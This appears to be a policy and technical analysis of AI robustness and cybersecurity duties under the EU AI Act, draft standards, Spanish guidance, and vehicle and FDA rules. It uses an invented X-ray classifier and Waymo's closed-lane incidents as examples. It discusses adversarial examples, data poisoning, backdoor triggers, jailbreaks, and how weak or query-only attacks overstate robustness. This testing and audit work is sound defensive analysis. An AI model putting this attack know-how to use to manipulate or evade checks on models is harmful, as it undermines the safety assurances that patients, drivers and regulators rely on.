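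On this reading, a provider cannot meet the duty just by choosing a minimum and reaching it. The X-ray classifier is 88 per cent accurate on the new scanner, above the developers' minimum of 85, but only 70 per cent accurate for bedridden patients. If a few hundred more training images of such patients would raise their figure substantially, the classifier is not yet as resilient as possible. The developers would also have to document the 70 per cent figure, because Annex IV of the Act calls for accuracy on the specific groups a system is meant for as well as overall.

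For attacks, paragraph 5 requires only that systems be "resilient", and technical solutions have to be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks". Nolte and colleagues infer that this duty is slightly weaker. They suggest this is because providers mostly control accidental causes but not attackers.

The suggested reason is only partly convincing. The X-ray developers cannot choose which scanner a hospital buys, but they can decide who may edit their training data. The wording could even support the opposite conclusion, since only "as resilient as possible" implies a limit. The reference to circumstances and risks supports Nolte and colleagues. However, the practical difference is probably small, because Article 9 allows some risk to remain in both cases.

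The call for balance is likely to matter more, because the two duties can conflict. Defences against attack often reduce accuracy on ordinary images, so a provider would have to justify using one by showing how likely an attack is and how much harm each kind of error does.

The Act leaves the choice of accuracy metric open, and Nolte and colleagues warn that a model can look more robust under one metric than another. They suggest research into "robustness hacking", by analogy with the selective choice of fairness measures. A provider can largely dispel suspicion of this by fixing the metric before running the tests.

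The Act does not define "consistent" performance either. Nolte and colleagues suggest measuring how much a metric varies over time, with low variance counting as consistent. A classifier that was always 60 per cent accurate would have no variance, so the measure is useful only alongside a minimum level of accuracy. Chance also adds variation, so a standard that limited variance would have to allow for sample size.

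### Organisational measures and accidental threats

Only paragraph 4 of Article 15 mentions organisational measures. For cybersecurity, the article refers only to technical solutions, although other EU laws on data protection and network security require organisational measures too. Nolte and colleagues say it is unclear whether providers must still take organisational measures against attacks. They note that Article 26 partly fills the gap by requiring deployers, the organisations that use a system, to take technical and organisational measures to follow the system's instructions.

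This gap matters for the X-ray classifier because some of the most useful protections against an attack are organisational, such as limiting which employees can change labels or requiring a second person to approve a new training set. The provider takes these measures before any hospital has instructions to follow. A provider that skipped them because paragraph 5 does not name them would have trouble showing that it had done enough to prevent data poisoning.

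The AI Act also conflicts with the EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019, which defines a cyber threat as any potential circumstance, event or action that could harm a network, an information system or its users. This definition includes accidents. If a failing memory chip changes one of the classifier's parameters, for example, that is a cybersecurity problem under the Cybersecurity Act but a robustness problem under the AI Act, unless somebody caused it on purpose.

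The difference matters because the AI Act links the two laws. Under Article 42, a system with a certificate under the Cybersecurity Act counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15, as far as the certificate covers them. Nolte and colleagues take this as a sign that the broader definition might apply to the AI Act too. It is safer for a provider to assume that a certificate helps only with paragraph 5, because Article 42 mentions only the cybersecurity requirements. If the certifier has examined accidental memory faults, the provider should still include that evidence in its file on paragraph 4.

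### Where intent is a poor guide

Paragraph 5 applies to "unauthorised third parties", a narrower group than attackers. An employee of the provider who deliberately mislabels X-rays is hardly a third party, and may be authorised to edit the labels. A credit applicant who moves money between accounts is entitled to submit an application. Nolte and colleagues place jailbreaks of language models under cybersecurity, but the person who writes a jailbreak is often a paying user.

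A sensible reading is that permission to use a system does not include permission to manipulate it. Paragraph 5 of Article 15 would then cover the applicant and the jailbreaker. The employee remains a difficult case, and the provider might have to rely on paragraph 4, which mentions faults that arise from interaction with people. Either way, providers have no good reason under Article 15 to leave insiders out of the tests, since paragraph 1 requires consistent performance whatever the cause.

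The last part of paragraph 4 requires providers to reduce feedback loops in systems that continue to learn after release. A model with fixed parameters can also change its environment and then lose accuracy, and Nolte and colleagues argue that providers may have to deal with this under paragraph 1. They add that researchers usually study biased outputs as a question of fairness, so a robustness team that reads only the robustness literature may miss the relevant methods.

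For most of the evidence about the invented classifier, the assignment is straightforward.

| Evidence | Paragraph of Article 15 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 88% accuracy on the new scanner, 70% for bedridden patients | 1 and 4 | Nobody chose the scanner or the patients to cause errors |
| Monthly checks by radiologists | 1 | They show whether performance stays consistent |
| Robust accuracy between 22% and 31% | 5 | The test simulates adversarial examples |
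| Rereading of a random sample of labels | 4 | It finds widespread mistakes but can easily miss a few planted labels |
| Search for backdoor triggers | 5 | A trigger may be the result of poisoning |
| Hashes of the stored parameters | 4 and 5 | A hash changes whether a memory fault or an intruder altered the file |

These assignments apply to a whole system, whereas most published tests are run on a model. Nolte and colleagues conclude from the wording of paragraph 5 that providers should assess each component separately, including training data, pre-trained parts and the model, and then combine the results. Combining them is difficult because components interact. If the hospital's archive compresses X-rays before they reach the classifier, the archive and the classifier could each pass their own tests while the compressed images cause errors. The developers should therefore run at least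 some of their X-rays through the complete system.

### General-purpose models

Article 55 of the Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, such as large language models, that pose a "systemic risk". The Act presumes such a risk when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Providers of these models must ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" and test the models against simulated attacks. Providers of other general-purpose models have neither duty. Nolte and colleagues found no equivalent duty to make systemic-risk models robust to distribution shifts or noise.

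The omission may have resulted from the negotiations. The Commission's first draft did not deal with general-purpose models, and legislators added them while the models were attracting wide media attention. Article 55 also requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks, which might lead them to test for shift where a failure could do large-scale damage. But that duty is much less direct than the one in Article 15(4).

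The gap matters most to companies that build on these models. Suppose a firm uses a large language model to rank job applicants, which is a high-risk use. The firm must meet Article 15 for the whole system, including resilience to unusual CVs and new job titles, even though the model's supplier had no explicit duty to test for these. The firm should ask for test results before signing a contract, and will probably have to collect its own shifted data.

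The cybersecurity duty for these models also covers both accidents and deliberate acts. Recital 115 lists "accidental model leakage" among the threats, along with cyberattacks, model theft and the circumvention of safety measures. An employee could cause such a leak by uploading a model's parameters to a public folder by mistake. Treating cybersecurity as protection against deliberate acts therefore fits Article 15 better than Article 55.

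It is unclear whether "adequate" in Article 55 demands less than "appropriate" in Article 15. Nolte and colleagues consider an argument that it does, because a general-purpose model faces so many possible threats that it may be reasonable to require only a minimum. But the French, Spanish, German and Italian versions of the Act each use a single word for both, which suggests that the difference in the English text is unintentional.

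### The draft cybersecurity standard

Technical standards are supposed to supply the details that the Act leaves out. The Commission asked two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write them, originally by April 2025. Following them is voluntary, but according to the JRC, the Commission's research centre, a system developed in accordance with a harmonised standard gets a presumption of conformity once the EU's Official Journal has published the standard's reference. An authority that disagrees then has to show how the system falls short.

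The first standard for the Act, EN 18286, appeared in July 2026. It sets requirements for an AI provider's quality management system (CEN-CENELEC, *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, 2026) and took legal effect on 14 October (Digital Policy Alert, *Harmonised standard on quality management system for EU AI Act*). A good management system may make robustness tests more reliable, but following this standard does not create a presumption that a classifier is robust.

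The relevant document for paragraph 5 is prEN 18282, a draft that the two organisations released for public comment, or "enquiry", in May 2026. Under the draft, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the provider describes the system's circumstances, identifies vulnerabilities and threats, decides which risks are relevant and chooses measures. The draft groups the measures for each of the five items in paragraph 5 under the Act's verbs, from "prevent" to "control". Another part covers generative models.

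The clause on testing begins with general requirements and the points in the lifecycle that trigger a test. Separate parts deal with poisoning, adversarial attacks, confidentiality, exploitation of the model or algorithm, and combined tests by a "red team" of people who play the attacker. The part on adversarial attacks covers the choice of relevant attacks, the design of the test and assumptions about the attacker's knowledge. The clause ends with acceptance criteria.

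These headings match much of what researchers recommend, particularly a stated threat model. But the whole clause is only about four pages long, so it has little room to specify budgets, numbers of restarts or how to design an adaptive attack for a particular defence. Two providers could probably follow it and run attacks of very different strength. The draft also lets a provider substitute another measure for a technique that is not reasonably attainable, if the technical documentation justifies the change. An auditor should read that justification closely, because a provider could use it to replace a strong attack with a weaker one that is easier to run.

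The draft defines an adversarial example as an input with "a small perturbation compared to a typical or expected input" that causes significantly different and unwanted behaviour. The definition does not include intent. A note adds that adversarial attacks rely on carefully crafting or selecting such inputs, which implies that an adversarial example can exist without an attack. By this wording, an X-ray that the classifier misreads because of slight compression is an adversarial example.

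The omission probably does not extend the provider's duties, because the draft's scope repeats the Act's phrase about inputs "designed to cause the model to make a mistake". But it could weaken the evidence, because a provider could test with random noise alone and report the result as resistance to adversarial examples. A report should describe how the tester produced the inputs and not rely on the term "adversarial examples".

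The definition is also too narrow in that it covers only small changes. It excludes a sticker on a road sign, or an ordinary photograph that somebody picked because the model gets it wrong. The draft separately defines model evasion as an attack that alters correct behaviour on particular inputs. That definition has no such limit and is a better basis for choosing tests. The draft's definition of data poisoning is broader than the Act's because it includes data that a system retrieves while in use.

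The draft leaves conventional cybersecurity to other standards, so providers need to know which vulnerabilities are specific to AI. Nolte and colleagues propose imagining that the AI model is replaced with a program that follows human-written rules. If the vulnerability disappears, it is specific to AI. Swapping one patient's X-ray for another's would mislead both the model and the program, so that threat belongs to conventional security.

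The thought experiment works less well for evasion. A spammer can get past a spam filter that has no AI model, only a handwritten list of forbidden words, by misspelling the words. Replacing a trained filter with the list would stop some attacks and allow others, so evasion in general would not count as specific to AI, even though paragraph 5 lists it as such. A provider should start from the Act's list and use the thought experiment only for vulnerabilities not on it.

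### The missing robustness standard

Work on paragraph 4 is much less advanced. The Commission's request lists accuracy and robustness as separate items, according to StandICT.eu's *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements*, but CEN and CENELEC planned one "trustworthiness framework" to cover them together with logging, transparency and human oversight. *AI trustworthiness framework*, from the German standards institute DIN, dates the start of a joint part on accuracy and robustness, prEN 18229-2, to May 2025. In Serbia, the comment period on the joint draft closed on 6 January 2026, according to ISS's *prSRPS EN 18229-2:2025*.

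The organisations then divided the work differently. By July 2026, Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), which gives Luxembourg's list of the main standards in preparation, showed transparency as the subject of Part 2 and had no part on robustness. On 4 August 2026, new projects began for accuracy (Part 4 in DIN's listing) and robustness (Part 5, or prEN 18229-5). One DIN entry is still titled "Accuracy and robustness" but describes transparency requirements, so people looking for the robustness draft can easily find the wrong document.

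Providers of Annex III systems have to comply by December 2027, 16 months after the robustness project began. The earlier joint draft took almost eight months from its start to the end of the comment period, and a draft must then still be revised, approved and published. The quality management standard took about eleven more weeks to gain legal effect after CEN-CENELEC announced it. A robustness standard could be ready by the deadline, but with little time to spare, and a provider that waits for it may have no time left to collect data. The X-ray developers have eight more months to comply.

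On 27 November 2026, the EU's ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the way CEN and CENELEC write the standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Copyright also restricts access to the published standards, which leads researchers to use their own definitions, according to *Lost in Vagueness*.

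ISO/IEC TR 24029-1, a technical report on the robustness of neural networks, already has European status. It sorts tests into statistical methods, which measure a drop in performance; formal methods, which provide proofs; and empirical methods, which rely on experiment and expert judgement. It describes robustness as maintaining performance under any circumstances, which no real system can do. *Lost in Vagueness* finds the report too general for providers to use in deciding what to test. A planned third part of the series is expected to cover both adversarial robustness and distribution shift.

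### The Spanish guide

Until the standard exists, some of the most detailed official advice is in a guide to the robustness requirement from Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025). The guide is not binding and was developed from a pilot project with companies. AESIA last revised it in December 2025, before the standards bodies reorganised their work, so it still names prEN 18229-2 as the future standard for accuracy and robustness.

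One of its examples is a system that helps police detect false crime reports. The danger is that the system relies on a few keywords and dismisses a genuine report. To test for this, the provider selects equal numbers of true and false reports and makes new versions of each by randomly replacing 5 per cent of the words with others from a large general Spanish word list. The provider then examines how much the system's answers vary between the original and altered reports.

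This test uses random noise, and it has the same weakness as adding noise to an X-ray. Suppose a report has 200 words and the system's answer depends on one of them. Each altered version changes ten words, so it has a 5 per cent chance of changing the one that matters, and the tester needs 59 versions for a 95 per cent chance of changing it. If the answer flips only when two particular words both change, about one version in 440 will change both. Someone who wants a false report to pass as true would look for those words directly. AESIA's example does not specify the number of versions or a limit on how many answers may change, so the provider has to set both.

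Replacing words at random also produces poor Spanish, and a system may do badly on nonsense but well on the different ways real people describe a theft, or the other way round. Some replacements change the facts, such as when "never" disappears from a statement, so a different answer may be right. Better evidence for paragraph 4 would come from reports that other police stations have collected, or from officers' rewordings of the same events. The random test takes little effort to add and can expose a system that depends extremely heavily on single words.

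AESIA's guide calls for checks of both local robustness, which concerns changes to particular inputs, and global robustness, which must hold for every possible input. Its example of local robustness is a classifier that still recognises a car after the picture is rotated by five degrees. A global guarantee is feasible for some properties, such as an insulin pump never exceeding a maximum dose. But no useful image classifier can guarantee that a small change will never alter its answer. A useful classifier must give different answers to different images, and somewhere between two such images there is a point where a tiny change switches the answer.

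AESIA would go further than the text of Article 15 and apply the rules on systems that continue to learn to systems that a provider retrains from time to time. This is sensible for the X-ray classifier. If doctors order more tests for patients whom the classifier flags, they will confirm more of the pneumonia it finds than of the pneumonia it misses, and a classifier retrained on those records could repeat the same mistakes. The risk is much the same whether the provider retrains it every night or once a year.

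The guide's backup plan for the police system is to run copies in several data centres, so that a failure at one does not stop the service. This protects against broken servers but not against distribution shift, because every copy of a model makes the same errors on the same inputs. A second model trained on the same data will share many of those errors. A useful backup for the X-ray classifier would be a radiologist who takes over when images look unlike the training data. AESIA also calls for systems that alert a person, or stop safely, when their robustness can no longer be guaranteed.

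The guide separates the two kinds of robustness less sharply than the Act does. It treats protection against adversarial attack as something cybersecurity contributes to robustness, and recommends adversarial training for language systems. It also suggests using certain ethical licences to establish guarantees of robustness. Licences can restrict how people use a model, but they are not evidence of how it performs.

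### Standards for particular uses

*Lost in Vagueness* argues that no single standard can specify how to test for robustness, because the right tests depend on the use, the data and the type of model. The Commission's request allows standards for particular sectors and calls for at least a range of technical options. But the JRC wants a small number of general standards, with additions for sectors only where strictly necessary, and wants them to be clear enough to guide the choice of tests. *Lost in Vagueness* considers it hardly feasible for standards to be both that general and that clear.

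It supports the argument with two studies of medical images that used similar neural networks but different tests. One group classified kidney cancer in tissue samples and ran six kinds of adversarial attack, each at three strengths. Another group trained a model to find signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays, using images from a hospital in Shenzhen, and tested it on American ones. Both groups measured the AUC before and after the attack or the change of dataset.

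The comparison shows that tests vary, but not that the two uses need different ones, because the researchers chose their questions and each system could face both shift and attack. The kidney study also involved a possible shift, since it trained on one collection of images and tested on another, from Aachen. Article 15 applies in full to both systems. The use can justify putting more effort into one kind of test, but a provider cannot ignore paragraph 5 just because shift seems more pressing.

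The tuberculosis study also has a flaw that a standard for chest X-rays could help prevent. The Shenzhen images showed confirmed tuberculosis, while the American ones showed features associated with the disease, so the meaning of a correct answer changed along with the hospital, as it did with Epic's sepsis model. A general standard can require providers to keep labels comparable, but only specialists can say which radiological findings are equivalent.

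*Lost in Vagueness* proposes general standards that define the terms and principles, with more specific standards for each field that list the likely disturbances and link them to tests. Because benchmarks can become outdated within months, it also proposes that the standards organisations run an online collection of good practice, which would record newer methods and providers' experience. The collection would also point providers to suitable "sandboxes", in which authorities supervise tests under realistic conditions.

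The collection would be quicker to update than a standard but would carry less legal weight, since the presumption of conformity comes only from standards listed in the Official Journal. It would also need independent editors, because providers have an incentive to recommend tests that their own products pass.

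## How vehicle, medical and US federal rules separate the two kinds

Carmakers and medical-device makers separated accidents from attacks before the EU AI Act did. The car industry had a specification for accidental failures of fault-free systems by 2019, two years before the Commission drafted the Act. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has published separate cybersecurity guidance for medical devices since 2014. These older rules are clearer than Article 15 about what evidence a tester needs for each kind of failure.

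### Faults, limits and attacks in road vehicles

A car can cause a crash even when every part works as designed, for instance because its cameras see poorly in low sun. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), usually called ISO 21448, deals with hazards of this kind. It calls the underlying weakness a functional insufficiency and the circumstances that expose it triggering conditions. The insufficiency can be in the specification, as when the developers never decided what the car should do at a closed lane, or in the performance, as when they did decide but the software misses the cones. The introduction lists a lack of robustness to varying sensor inputs and environmental conditions among the causes, and says such causes are particularly relevant to machine learning.

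ISO 21448 leaves broken parts to an older series, ISO 26262, and attacks to ISO/SAE 21434. Non-adversarial robustness is therefore divided between two standards, with tests in simulated fog providing evidence for ISO 21448 and tests that simulate a failing memory chip providing it for ISO 26262.

Under ISO 21448, developers set acceptance criteria for the remaining risk, list possible triggering conditions and test the car in scenarios they know to be hazardous. They must then evaluate the risk from hazardous scenarios that nobody has thought of, using evidence such as long road tests. After release, they monitor the cars in use. The separate step for unknown scenarios is sensible because any list of shifts is incomplete, although no amount of driving can show that the remaining risk is zero. ISO lists the standard as "to be revised", so testers should check for a new edition.

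ISO/SAE's *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021) requires developers to work out what an attacker could damage, by what path, and how easily. Developers assess this ease, called "attack feasibility", instead of estimating a frequency as they would for an accident.

The cybersecurity standard doesn't prescribe any particular technology. Low robust accuracy on road signs would matter to the threat analysis only if an attacker could make the harmful change to a real sign or access the camera's data. Someone who can already rewrite that data may have easier ways to cause a crash, much as an intruder in the X-ray archive can swap whole images.

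ISO standards are voluntary, but UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) is binding in the countries that apply it. A manufacturer needs a certificate for its cybersecurity management system, valid for up to three years, and then an approval for each vehicle type. The approval authority checks the documents and tests a vehicle, concentrating on the risks the manufacturer rated as high. It must refuse approval if the manufacturer did not assess the risks exhaustively or did not test sufficiently.

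After the sale, manufacturers must still monitor their vehicles for attacks, respond to them, and log enough data to analyse both attempted and successful ones. Regulation 155 does not specify which data a camera-based driving system must log. A log of network traffic would not show that somebody had put a sticker on a sign, so a tester should ask whether the car also keeps the images it acted on.

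| Cause of a dangerous error | Document | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A failing memory chip changes a stored parameter | ISO 26262 | Simulated hardware faults |
| The car does not recognise a closed lane | ISO 21448 | Tests in known scenarios, a search for unknown ones, monitoring on the road |
| Someone sends the car false map data | ISO/SAE 21434 and Regulation 155 | Threat analysis, simulated attacks, logs that allow an investigation |

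### Waymo's cars in closed freeway lanes

In 2026, Waymo's driverless taxis repeatedly drove into freeway lanes that construction crews had closed. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed with the US road-safety agency NHTSA, describes the first cases. In six incidents in Phoenix in April, cars passed ramp-closure signs and entered planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones into lanes where work was under way. Waymo restricted freeway driving, recalled 3,871 driving systems, changed the software and began to return to freeways on 25 June.

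The problem came back in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, without any collisions or injuries. In one case, three cars entered a closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) dates the Burlingame case to 5 November, but the recall documents list three incidents on 9 November, which fits other reports better.

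California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. A DMV spokesman called them "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering active construction zones, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. The DMV also cited a car that appeared to try to get around a highway patrol unit holding back traffic. Waymo then stopped driverless freeway trips nationwide, which it had offered in five of its 13 operating areas, as Aguilar Prieto (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*.

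Waymo later filed two recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles. One concerned cars that did not stay stopped when police signalled by hand, a problem Waymo had already fixed with new software. The other concerned closed freeway lanes. When Rivers wrote on 30 November, Waymo had no final remedy and was keeping the cars off freeways.

These were non-adversarial failures, because the crews put out the cones to guide drivers, not to mislead Waymo's software. It is less clear whether they were also cases of distribution shift, because the filing does not describe the training data, and lane closures are so common on American roads that the developers must have known about them. According to NHTSA's report, the software failed to recognise the construction zone, wrongly prioritised avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both.

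The two causes need different tests. A tester could find a failure of recognition with photographs of unfamiliar cones and signs. To find the wrong priority, the tester has to run the complete driving system in situations that combine a closed lane with a second hazard, because a car might identify every cone correctly and still drive between two of them to avoid a truck.

The published counts don't show whether the June software helped. The filing describes 13 incidents in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May, and the November recall lists 11 in 40 days. But neither figure comes with the number of closures the cars handled correctly, and Waymo's cars may have driven more or less on freeways in the later period. A useful measure would be entries per closure encountered. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a car enters fewer than one closure in 1,000, a tester would need about 3,000 closures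 with no entries. These should not include closures that the developers used to design the fix.

Waymo reports 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but that average does not settle the matter either, because it covers all the company's driverless miles and very few of them run past a closed freeway lane. According to Potter, the DMV will lift the restriction only when Waymo shows that its cars reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. California has also broadened the data that companies must report, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. The reports would help most if they included successful encounters as well as incidents.

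### If someone had caused it

Suppose the same cars had entered the same lanes because an intruder had altered their map data. In a country that applies Regulation 155, the manufacturer would have to detect and respond to the attack, reconstruct it from its logs, and update its risk assessment. If its management system did not meet the requirements, the manufacturer could lose the certificate on which its approvals depend.

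The United States does not apply the regulation, and carmakers there certify their own vehicles. An attack could still have led to a recall, because US recall law covers any defect that creates an unreasonable risk to safety, no matter who exploits it. In 2015 Fiat Chrysler recalled about 1.4 million vehicles after two researchers took control of a Jeep over its internet connection. California could presumably have restricted Waymo's permit too, since the danger to construction workers would have been the same.

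An attack would mainly have changed the investigation and the retest. After an attack, investigators need to preserve the altered data, find out how the intruder got in and check whether other cars are affected. They may also have to withhold details until a fix is ready. The retest has to use an adaptive attack instead of a fresh sample of closures.

A person could also lure a car into a closed lane by moving the cones, without touching any electronics. UNECE defines cybersecurity as protection from "cyber threats to electrical or electronic components", which fits a moved cone badly. ISO 21448 covers foreseeable misuse by other road users but excludes cybersecurity threats, so whether it applies is also open to argument. In 2023, activists in San Francisco immobilised driverless taxis by placing traffic cones on their bonnets. A developer should count how often people do such things and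 also search for the most harmful arrangement of cones, but neither will happen if the safety and cybersecurity teams each leave cones to the other.

### Medical devices in the United States

To sell the invented X-ray classifier in the United States, its developers would need the FDA's authorisation, and a significant change to the model could require a new application. That is a problem for a classifier that has to be retrained for new scanners. Congress addressed this in 2022 by allowing manufacturers to submit a predetermined change control plan, which the FDA reviews together with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes described in the plan without applying again.

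The August 2025 version of the FDA's guidance recommends that these plans have three parts: a description of the planned changes, a method for carrying out and testing each one, and an assessment of the benefits and risks. With such a plan, the X-ray developers could make something close to a robustness claim in advance. For example, they could plan to retrain the classifier whenever a hospital buys a new type of scanner. They would specify how many new images they will collect and who will label them, and promise to release the retrained model only if it is at least 85 per cent accurate on the new scanner and no worse than before on the old ones.

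A plan covers only the changes that the manufacturer foresaw, so someone also has to watch for unforeseen ones. The FDA's fullest advice on this, a January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, recommends that manufacturers explain how they will monitor a model's performance after release, because patients, diseases and input data can all change. Epic's sepsis model, which did much worse at Michigan than its developer had reported, shows why hospitals need such monitoring.

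The February 2026 version of a separate FDA guidance on cybersecurity treats security risk management as a distinct process from safety risk management. The manufacturer submits a threat model, a list of the device's software components and the results of security tests, including penetration tests, in which specialists try to break in. The FDA also asks how independent those specialists were. For devices that can connect to the internet, federal law has required the component list and a plan for handling vulnerabilities found after release since 2023.

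Like the car industry's standard, the guidance recommends judging a security risk by how easily someone could exploit a vulnerability, not by how probable the harm is. The X-ray developers would therefore present the 88 per cent on the new scanner with an estimate of how many patients it affects, and the 31 per cent under attack with an account of who could alter an X-ray and what access they would need.

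Adversarial training is hard to classify under this scheme. Under FDA guidance from 2017, a manufacturer probably does not need a new application for a change that strengthens security and has no other effect on the device. An adversarially trained X-ray classifier would not qualify, because it gives different answers on ordinary X-rays and will often be less accurate on them. The developers would have to test it again under distribution shift, and either include the change in their plan or submit a new application.

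The 2025 draft also shows how hard it is to separate the two subjects. Its list of threats to AI includes not only data poisoning and evasion but also performance drift, because an attacker could deliberately change the data to make a model worse. The same fall in accuracy could therefore belong under monitoring or cybersecurity, and the manufacturer could not tell which from the accuracy figure alone.

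### NIST's framework and its taxonomy of attacks

The standards institute NIST published version 1.0 of its AI Risk Management Framework, which is voluntary and applies to every sector, in January 2023. The framework lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI and puts the two kinds of robustness under different ones. "Valid and reliable" includes robustness, which the framework equates with generalisability, a system's ability to maintain its performance in varied circumstances. "Secure and resilient" covers adversarial examples, data poisoning and the theft of models or training data.

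The framework's recommendations for measurement follow the same division. One is that organisations demonstrate that a system is valid and reliable, and document how far its results generalise beyond the conditions in which they developed it. Another is that they evaluate its security and resilience. The framework contains no thresholds or test procedures, so the X-ray developers could use it to organise their results but not to decide whether 85 per cent is enough.

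The word "resilient" makes the division somewhat less clear. The framework calls systems resilient if they can withstand unexpected adverse events or unexpected changes in their environment, and a new scanner is arguably such a change. It also describes resilience as related to robustness. An organisation that assigns all of "secure and resilient" to its security staff may therefore unknowingly make them responsible for some distribution shifts, while its data scientists assume that shifts are their own responsibility.

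NIST's more detailed document, the 2025 taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues (NIST AI 100-2), covers only attacks. It is a good checklist for the claim about altered X-rays, but a developer who worked through all of it still wouldn't know how the model performs with the new scanner or the bedridden patients. A claim that a model was "tested against the NIST taxonomy" therefore doesn't show a buyer that it is robust in general.

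### One regime or two

There are good reasons to keep the regimes separate. Testing for shift and testing for attack require different skills, and few people have both. In a combined assessment, a strong result on one could easily hide a weak result on the other.

Reporting also differs between accidental failures and attacks. When a classifier fails on a certain scanner, other hospitals with that scanner should hear about it at once. When a researcher finds a way to manipulate the classifier, early publication could help attackers, so manufacturers and researchers usually agree to wait until a fix is available. A single reporting rule would either delay warnings about accidental failures or reveal methods of attack too early.

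The weakness of separate regimes is that someone has to choose between them before knowing the cause of a failure. Suppose the monthly checks at the fourth hospital show the classifier's accuracy falling from 88 to 80 per cent. The monitoring team suspects an update to the scanner's software, which has happened before, so it retrains the classifier on recent images, as the approved change plan allows. If someone has been altering images in the archive, the altered images are now in the training set. The retrained model may still pass its test, because the test images come from the same archive. Since the FDA approved the plan in advance, it does not review the change.

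The developers can reduce this risk by adding a security check to the change plan. Before any retraining, they would compare a sample of archived images with the originals on the scanner, confirm that the model's stored parameters still match their hashes, and check who has had access to the archive. They should also keep a test set outside the hospital's systems. These checks might delay retraining by a few days, and radiologists could read the X-rays without the classifier in the meantime.

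Rules that apply to harm regardless of its cause close part of the gap. US manufacturers generally have 30 days to tell the FDA about a death or serious injury that their device may have caused or contributed to, even if they don't know why it happened. Vehicle recalls work similarly. But these rules depend on somebody noticing that the device or vehicle was involved. That is easier with a car that drives among construction workers than with a pneumonia case that a classifier missed, which may look like an ordinary difficult diagnosis.

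Separate regimes for testing before release therefore seem justified, as long as one person is responsible for checking that every plausible failure appears in at least one of the two plans. Incidents are better handled jointly at first, with the safety and security teams both receiving every unexplained failure. Neither team then has to guess the cause before the evidence is in, and they can still file separate reports once they know it.

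## Writing and judging a robustness report

Whichever rules apply, somebody has to report the test results, and somebody else has to decide whether they support the developers' claims. Owotogbe and colleagues call that decision an audit and distinguish it from a test, which produces observations of a system under particular conditions. An auditor judges whether those observations, together with logs, documents and monitoring records, are enough to support the claim.

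### Forty-four requirements for an audit

Their 2026 study sets out what any method of auditing robustness should cover. They screened 2,890 records, kept 74 studies and derived 43 requirements from them. They then asked 128 researchers and practitioners to rate each one, and 81 per cent of the ratings were "agree" or "strongly agree". By the study's own thresholds, 41 had strong support and the other two had support. They added a 44th in response to comments from respondents, but nobody rated it. It requires auditors to identify models, data and services from outside suppliers, and to state how limited access to them restricts the conclusion.

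Two of the requirements do the most to keep the two kinds of evidence separate. First, an audit must state whether it covers adversarial robustness, non-adversarial robustness or both, and list the specific conditions and exclusions. Second, each test must match the problem being assessed, and the audit must give the test's conditions, its measure and how to interpret the result. An auditor who followed both could not accept a test with random noise as support for the claim about altered X-rays. A further documentation requirement ties the conclusion to a particular system, model, dataset and set of test conditions.

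Owotogbe and colleagues make clear that nobody has yet tried the set of requirements in real audits. The survey shows that the requirements seem relevant to people in the field, not that they improve audits or lead two auditors to the same conclusion. Some requirements, such as checking data quality, are also easy to agree with. Many respondents were young or new to the work: 57 per cent were aged 18 to 24, and 40 per cent had less than a year's experience of assessing or auditing robustness.

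Another limitation is that the literature search returned only papers that mentioned practitioners or similar groups and an interview or survey, so it may have missed technical work on robustness. That may be why none of the 44 requirements specifies an adaptive attack. The set is a useful checklist of what to cover, but a reviewer needs the security literature to judge whether an attack was strong enough.

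### What an auditor can establish with each kind of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between access to a system's answers, access to its internals, and access to the documents and data behind it.

An auditor with query access, also called black-box access, can send inputs and read the answers, which is enough to measure accuracy under many distribution shifts. The fourth hospital could send the X-ray classifier 1,000 of its own labelled images and measure its accuracy as well as the developers could. The hospital should choose the images itself and keep them private, because a developer who knows the test cases can adjust the model's answers to them.

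Query access limits evidence about attacks much more, because the auditor cannot compute gradients. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) measured this on an adversarially trained ImageNet classifier, with a budget of 4 levels out of 255. AutoAttack, the standard suite, succeeded on 43.84 per cent of the images. The best attack that used only the model's answers succeeded on 16.05 per cent, and attacks prepared on a substitute model succeeded on less than 3 per cent. An auditor with query access alone would have greatly overestimated this model's robustness. Query access can still expose an undefended model. Against one of the same design, most of the query and substitute-model attacks succeeded on more than 40 per cent of images, and the best on about 90 per cent.

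Casper and colleagues add that, without further assumptions, no finite number of queries can rule out failures. Confirming a failure is much easier. An auditor with query access could submit the 690 misclassified images that the X-ray developers found, check that each is within the budget, and confirm the result in an afternoon.

Access to the model's internals, or white-box access, lets an auditor run gradient attacks, compute certificates and search properly for backdoors. But it doesn't include the training data, so the auditor can't check whether the "new" scanner's images were in the training set, or whether the model learned from markers that other hospitals don't use. Among conclusions from tests of the finished model, those about distribution shift are therefore the most limited. Data poisoning also remains largely unchecked.

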